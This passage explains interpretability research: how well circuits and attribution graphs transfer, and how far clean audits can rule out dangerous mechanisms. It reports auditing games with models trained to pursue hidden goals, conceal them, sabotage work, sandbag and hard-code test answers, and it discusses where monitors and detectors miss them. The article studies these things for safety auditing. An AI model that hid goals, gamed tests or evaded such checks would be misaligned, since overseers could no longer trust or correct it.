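Running a circuit on new prompts tests transfer better than counting shared connections. In experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Faithfulness scores can also mislead, especially on single prompts, because they are divided by the size of the model's own response. When that response is weak, a small error can look very large. Wu and colleagues conclude that most extremely poor scores arise this way and don't mean that the circuit has failed.

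### Feature splitting

Another problem for attribution graphs is that what a person would count as one concept may correspond to many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context for the word. This problem, called feature splitting, became worse as the transcoder grew.

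Suppose two "during" features do the same job, but one prompt activates only the first and another prompt activates only the second. The graphs for these prompts then have no "during" feature in common. Counting shared features therefore gives a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises, provided the shared features play the same role in each graph.

Researchers can group the split features into a supernode, but this may lose information. They could also use a smaller transcoder, whose features are more general, but it would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution may be a hierarchy with both broad and narrow features.

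The size of the units matters for other kinds of circuit too. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then measured what share of each circuit's units appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. The median was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLPs but only 3.9% for neurons. The share was only slightly higher for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B than for neurons.

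Many heads and MLPs seem to recur because the model needs them for almost everything, which makes the high figure less encouraging. Disabling the recurring heads and MLPs for one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those for another task.

Some evidence suggests that different prompts share a smaller core of features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models build up the information that probes read, using 100 prompts for each concept, such as toxicity. The graphs differed at their edges, but the features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. A random feature is a weak baseline, since most features are inactive on any given prompt.

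### Weights that apply to every prompt

The connections between transcoder features partly depend on fixed weights, so in principle researchers could read these weights once instead of tracing prompts. Take a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer. The direct weight between them is

V(s→t) = d(s→t) · e(t)

where d(s→t) is the sum of everything the source writes to the layers before the target, and e(t) is the direction that the target reads. This weight is the same for every prompt.

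Most of these weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even pairs that are never active together. Such weights, known as interference, can be large but have no effect on what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many had no clear link to games.

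One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

corrected weight = V(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the two activations and E is the average over a dataset. In an example with invented numbers, a weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the source's activation, averaged in this way, is 20. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

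The second invented case also shows the drawback. The correction can turn a tiny weight into an important one, so the result depends heavily on which features were active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that this makes the result dependent on the dataset. The correction can therefore miss a connection that matters only on unusual prompts. The direct weights also leave out information that attention moves between words.

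The other remedy is to study a narrow set of prompts, and this worked well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku were interpretable. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". This gave a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59.

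A short argument explains why the model needs these intermediate features. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, so that its input is g(a) + h(b), where g and h are the contributions of the first and second number. Then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total is above a threshold. If f and g are the contributions of the first and second numbers, then [f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be above its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above it too, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature of this kind can therefore recognise a sum in one step. This follows from the form of the calculation,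 so it also holds for sums that nobody traced.

Addition is unusually easy to check thoroughly. Researchers can't, for example, check features against every possible request for medical advice. Results on addition also may not hold for longer numbers. Sun found that importance rankings in Gemma 2 2B changed with the number of digits.

### Which similarities justify transfer

A circuit is most likely to hold on new prompts that differ from the original ones only in ways the circuit search has already sampled, such as new names in the same sentence template. Even then, it helps to run the search on several samples. Wu and colleagues found that an existing method returned noticeably different circuits for different samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset. Their own method was usually more stable.

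Similarity in meaning is a much weaker reason to expect a circuit to hold on other inputs. Two prompts can ask for the same thing and have the same answer but use different circuits, as the prompts with reversed names do in GPT-2 Small. An explanation can also fail when the new prompt is only slightly different. Adding three words about Mary left the circuit's components in place but made the accepted explanation wrong.

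Similarity inside the model is better evidence. If the same connections matter on a new prompt as on the traced ones, the old explanation is more likely to hold. Attribution patching can estimate which connections matter with far less work than reading a new graph. Because its scores are noisy, researchers should also run the old circuit on the new prompt and check that it matches the model, including where the model is unsure or wrong. Getting the right answer isn't enough, because the circuit may be doing better than the model, as in the experiment with Mary.

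Researchers can run these checks only once they have the new prompt. For prompts nobody has written yet, they have to rely on having sampled enough variety, and a small sample can easily miss a family of circuits. If a family covers 5% of the ways to word a task, a random sample of 15 wordings has about a 46% chance of missing it.

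## What traces say about behaviours nobody traced

Suppose a developer traces a new model on many prompts and finds no dangerous mechanism. How much safer the model should then seem depends on how likely such a mechanism was before tracing, and on how often tracing would have found one if it existed.

### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two quantities. Let π be the probability, before any tracing, that the model has a dangerous mechanism. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that tracing would find the mechanism if the model had one. If tracing never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

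P(dangerous | clean) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so π is 10%. A method that detects a quarter of the dangerous models finds 25 and clears the other 75 along with the 900 safe ones, so a cleared model still has a 75/975, or 7.7%, chance of being dangerous. A method that detects 90% clears only 10 dangerous models, which lowers that chance to 10/910, or 1.1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a detection rate of about 99.1%.

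False alarms make a clean result less informative. If the method that catches a quarter of dangerous models also flags 20% of safe ones, only 720 of the 900 safe models pass. A cleared model then has a 9.4% chance of being dangerous, barely below the initial 10%.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, but they were explaining behaviours they had already observed. To detect a dangerous mechanism, an auditor has to find a prompt on which it is active, get a readable graph and recognise the danger in it. The detection rate could therefore be far below a quarter. It could also be higher, because an auditor can trace many prompts and needs only one of them to work.

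Extra traces help only if they don't all miss the same things. Ten traces, each with an independent one-in-four chance of detection, would bring the 10% down to 0.6%. Suppose instead that tracing always misses half of all dangerous mechanisms, perhaps because the transcoder has no features for them, and detects each of the rest half the time. A single trace would still detect a quarter of dangerous mechanisms on average, but no number of traces could bring the 10% below 5.3%.

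A developer can also use random traces to put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs on a share p of inputs, the chance that it appears in none of n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the behaviour appears in none of 1,000 random traces, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.3%, or 3,000 occurrences per million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million traces without the behaviour. Reading them at one to two hours each would take 1,500 to 3,000 years of full-time work.

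The rule assumes that a trace always reveals the behaviour when it occurs. If a trace reveals it only a quarter of the time, the bound after 1,000 traces rises to about 1.2%. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. A thousand prompts from last month's ordinary use provide no bound for prompts written by an attacker, and even a small change of wording can change the circuit. A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody sampled, but researchers have produced such proofs only for very small networks.

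When a behaviour is visible in the output, reading outputs gives the same bound as tracing with far less work. Tracing has an advantage when the internal sign of a problem occurs more often than the problem itself, as with a hidden goal that is active in every conversation but rarely changes the answer.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models with known problems. They train a problem into a model, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. This is called an auditing game.

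In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model's training text included fictional research on the biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases, and it began to act on others too. The researchers also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it kept its goal secret when asked.

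*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden goal. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some teams used interpretability tools productively. Four teams are too few for a useful estimate of the detection rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, so we can learn little about false alarms from their success.

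Fresh copies of an AI agent can replay the game, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The researchers developed the agent on this same game, so it may do worse on a new one.

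AuditBench extends the test to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Of the four models for each behaviour, two learned it from documents that describe it and two from conversations that demonstrate it. In each pair, one model had stronger training against confessing.

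The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text rather than as chat.

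The tools that read or change activations did less well. They included sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and models trained to describe activations in words, but not circuit tracing. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

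One reason was that the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to particular tests. The autoencoder showed directly relevant features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The detection rate of an internal method therefore depends partly on who reads the results, and this would also apply to attribution graphs.

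The table shows what each success rate would mean for a model with a 10% prior risk, if the rate also held for natural problems and there were no false alarms.

| Investigation | Planted behaviours found | Risk left after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, hidden goal | 13% | 8.8% |
| AuditBench, average over all tools on the hardest type of model | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
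| Pooled agents, hidden goal | 42% | 6.1% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| AuditBench, best tool on the type of model it suited best | 86.6% | 1.5% |

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign models with nothing planted in them. An automated agent tested each of the five in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The auditor was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs and gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being one.

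This behavioural audit did not use circuit tracing, and the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. The sample was also only three, so a method with a true detection rate of 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but their average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved at times. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A developer who averaged over thousands of traces could miss a rare warning sign in the same way.

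Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which investigators tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Investigators who could only prompt the models and read their answers failed. Good results from prompting in AuditBench may therefore not carry over to every kind of concealment.

### Attribution graphs of the hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs for the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. They trained their cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million features, on pretraining text that included the fictional research but no conversations with an assistant. One feature represented the biases of reward models. In pretraining text, it was active almost only in passages about the fictional research or the biases that research described.

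They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations with an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five other features related to the biases were active on 19% to 100% of the conversations, and on at most 3% of the prompts without the format.

This is encouraging for anyone studying behaviours that nobody has traced. Training had apparently tied the goal to the assistant character, so a sign of it appeared even in conversations where the goal had no visible effect. An auditor who noticed the feature would not have needed to guess which questions made the model misbehave. Lindsey and colleagues suggest inspecting features tied to the conversation format to find a model's most ingrained traits.

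A feature that is always active may have little influence on some answers, so the researchers traced three answers. In the first, the model wrote a one-line poem and then added a rhyme about having written it. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of such an addition fell from about 48% to 12%.

In the second case, the model listed law schools and then changed the subject. Across 50 samples, it told the user to report crimes to the emergency services 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

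The third answer was "chocolate", in reply to a question about the best ingredient for soup. The path from the bias features to this answer was weak. Most of the support came directly from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs and aromatics. Lindsey and colleagues think that training had created a separate tendency to mention chocolate in any recipe. The bias features still mattered, because suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

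An auditor who traced only the soup answer and looked at its strongest paths could easily have concluded that the model had a harmless quirk about recipes. The same visible behaviour can come from both a general goal and a narrow habit, and the graph of one answer may show mainly the habit.

Lindsey and colleagues knew about the hidden goal before they built the graphs. Their results show that tracing can describe how such a goal works, but not how often tracing would find one.

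### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models received narrow extra training for a single behaviour. They cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a problem that arises naturally might be more spread out.

The model with the hidden goal was also unusual because its training text described the biases explicitly. The transcoder learned from the same text, so it had a good chance of forming a feature for them. A natural goal may have no documents describing it, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their methods could identify subtler goals of this kind.

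Other differences make planted behaviours harder to find. Researchers train the models not to confess them, while a model with a natural quirk may reveal it to anyone who asks. Results in AuditBench also varied widely with the training method. The most effective tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in one type of model, but in the hardest type no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which type best represents future frontier models, so developers can't assume that the results for any one type apply to a new model.

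### Estimating rare behaviour directly

Some researchers try to estimate how often a behaviour will occur without explaining its mechanism. Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a token t, the aim is to estimate

q = P(M(x) = t) for x drawn from D

where M(x) is the token that the model scores highest. If q is one in a billion, random sampling would need about a billion inputs to find a single case.

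One approach searches for inputs that produce a target token, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs were. Another splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. A thousand recorded activations give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the originals did. This method assumes the two parts vary independently, which is often false in language models.

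Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no suitable input. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate. Earlier comparisons had also calibrated the estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

Their own method breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes new variations of them and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage. For example, if half of the population passes each of 30 stages, the estimate is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion.

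Parulekar and Liu tested probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion on transformers with one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than the recombination method on two of the models and about as accurate on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might prefer that bias, since underestimating a danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

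All of this concerns the probability of one token in a very small model, on inputs from a known distribution. A harmful behaviour in a large model can take many forms and span thousands of tokens.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models and more realistic harms. They used the fact that a model's answers vary between samples, so a prompt that fails to get dangerous instructions on the first try may succeed once in 10,000 tries. They call a prompt's chance of success on each try its elicitation probability, p. Measuring p gives much more information than recording a single safe answer.

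The highest values of p tend to rise predictably as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the relationship between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare they are. They then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. In an invented example, suppose the most effective prompt succeeds once in 10,000 tries among 100 prompts, and once in 1,000 tries among 1,000 prompts. If the trend continues, the most effective of 100,000 prompts should succeed about 2% of the time.

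They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the tests of the most effective prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

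Forecasts like these go beyond the rule of three because they use near misses as well as failures. But they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and they need near misses to exist. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and no test prompt contains anything similar, the measured probabilities may give no warning.

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch behaviours nobody has traced. A detector learns what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted inputs, then flags new inputs on which the activity looks substantially different. Researchers don't need to know the problem in advance or understand the circuit. If the detector worked well, it could also warn them when an old trace might no longer apply.

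Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many kinds of detector on models with planted quirks. Some distinguished normal from anomalous inputs very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings, but that both the detectors and the ways of testing them need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

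### Can interpretability rule out deception?

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues discussed what attribution graphs could contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They were hopeful about tracing as an auditing tool, but thought it very likely that their method would miss important computation. A failure to find problems would therefore provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. The fall from 10% to 7.7% in the first calculation is roughly this kind of update. METR's reviewers had a similar doubt about Anthropic's evidence as a whole.

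A deceptive model will also give reassuring answers when people test it, so a model's behaviour is weak evidence of its honesty. In his 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that interpretability would become a kind of "brain scan" with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, use training to correct the problems they found and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

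Even if Anthropic meets that goal, a clean scan may leave considerable risk. "Most" could mean anything over half, and if the detection rate is just over half, a clean scan lowers a 10% risk only to about 5%.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded to the essay in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. Nanda once believed interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda now thinks that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide them for AI far more capable than people.

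Nanda's central objection is that proving a negative is very hard. Researchers who understand 99% of a model could still miss the part that matters. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but is not sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers can't interpret it with existing tools. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, because that requires only one convincing discovery.

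One commenter on the post proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deceptive circuit. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covered. Nanda added that learned features can carry information researchers don't notice, and that parts that make sense individually may do something unexpected together.

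Another reply was that researchers need much less than a complete inventory. If AI models help to train their successors, it might be enough to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one generation to the next. This is easier to measure, but the results would be misleading if later models hid their deception better, because the measured level could fall while the real level rose.

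Another commenter defended Amodei's point about behaviour. If a safe model and a dangerous one give identical answers in every test, behavioural testing can't tell them apart, so some access to the inside of the model is necessary. This is a good argument for looking inside, but it doesn't show that present methods would detect the difference.

In a July 2025 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI" would still be extremely helpful as one safeguard among several. The pragmatic approach Nanda presented that December in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is consistent with this view.

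The value of an extra safeguard depends on how many problems it catches that the others miss. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and tracing and a behavioural test each catch half of them. If their misses are independent, a model that passes both has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If they miss the same models, the chance is 5.3%, the same as with either test alone.

One AuditBench model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. Access to a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask the right questions. But with either of two prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts, so in this case the autoencoder improved on chat but revealed nothing that better prompting would have missed.
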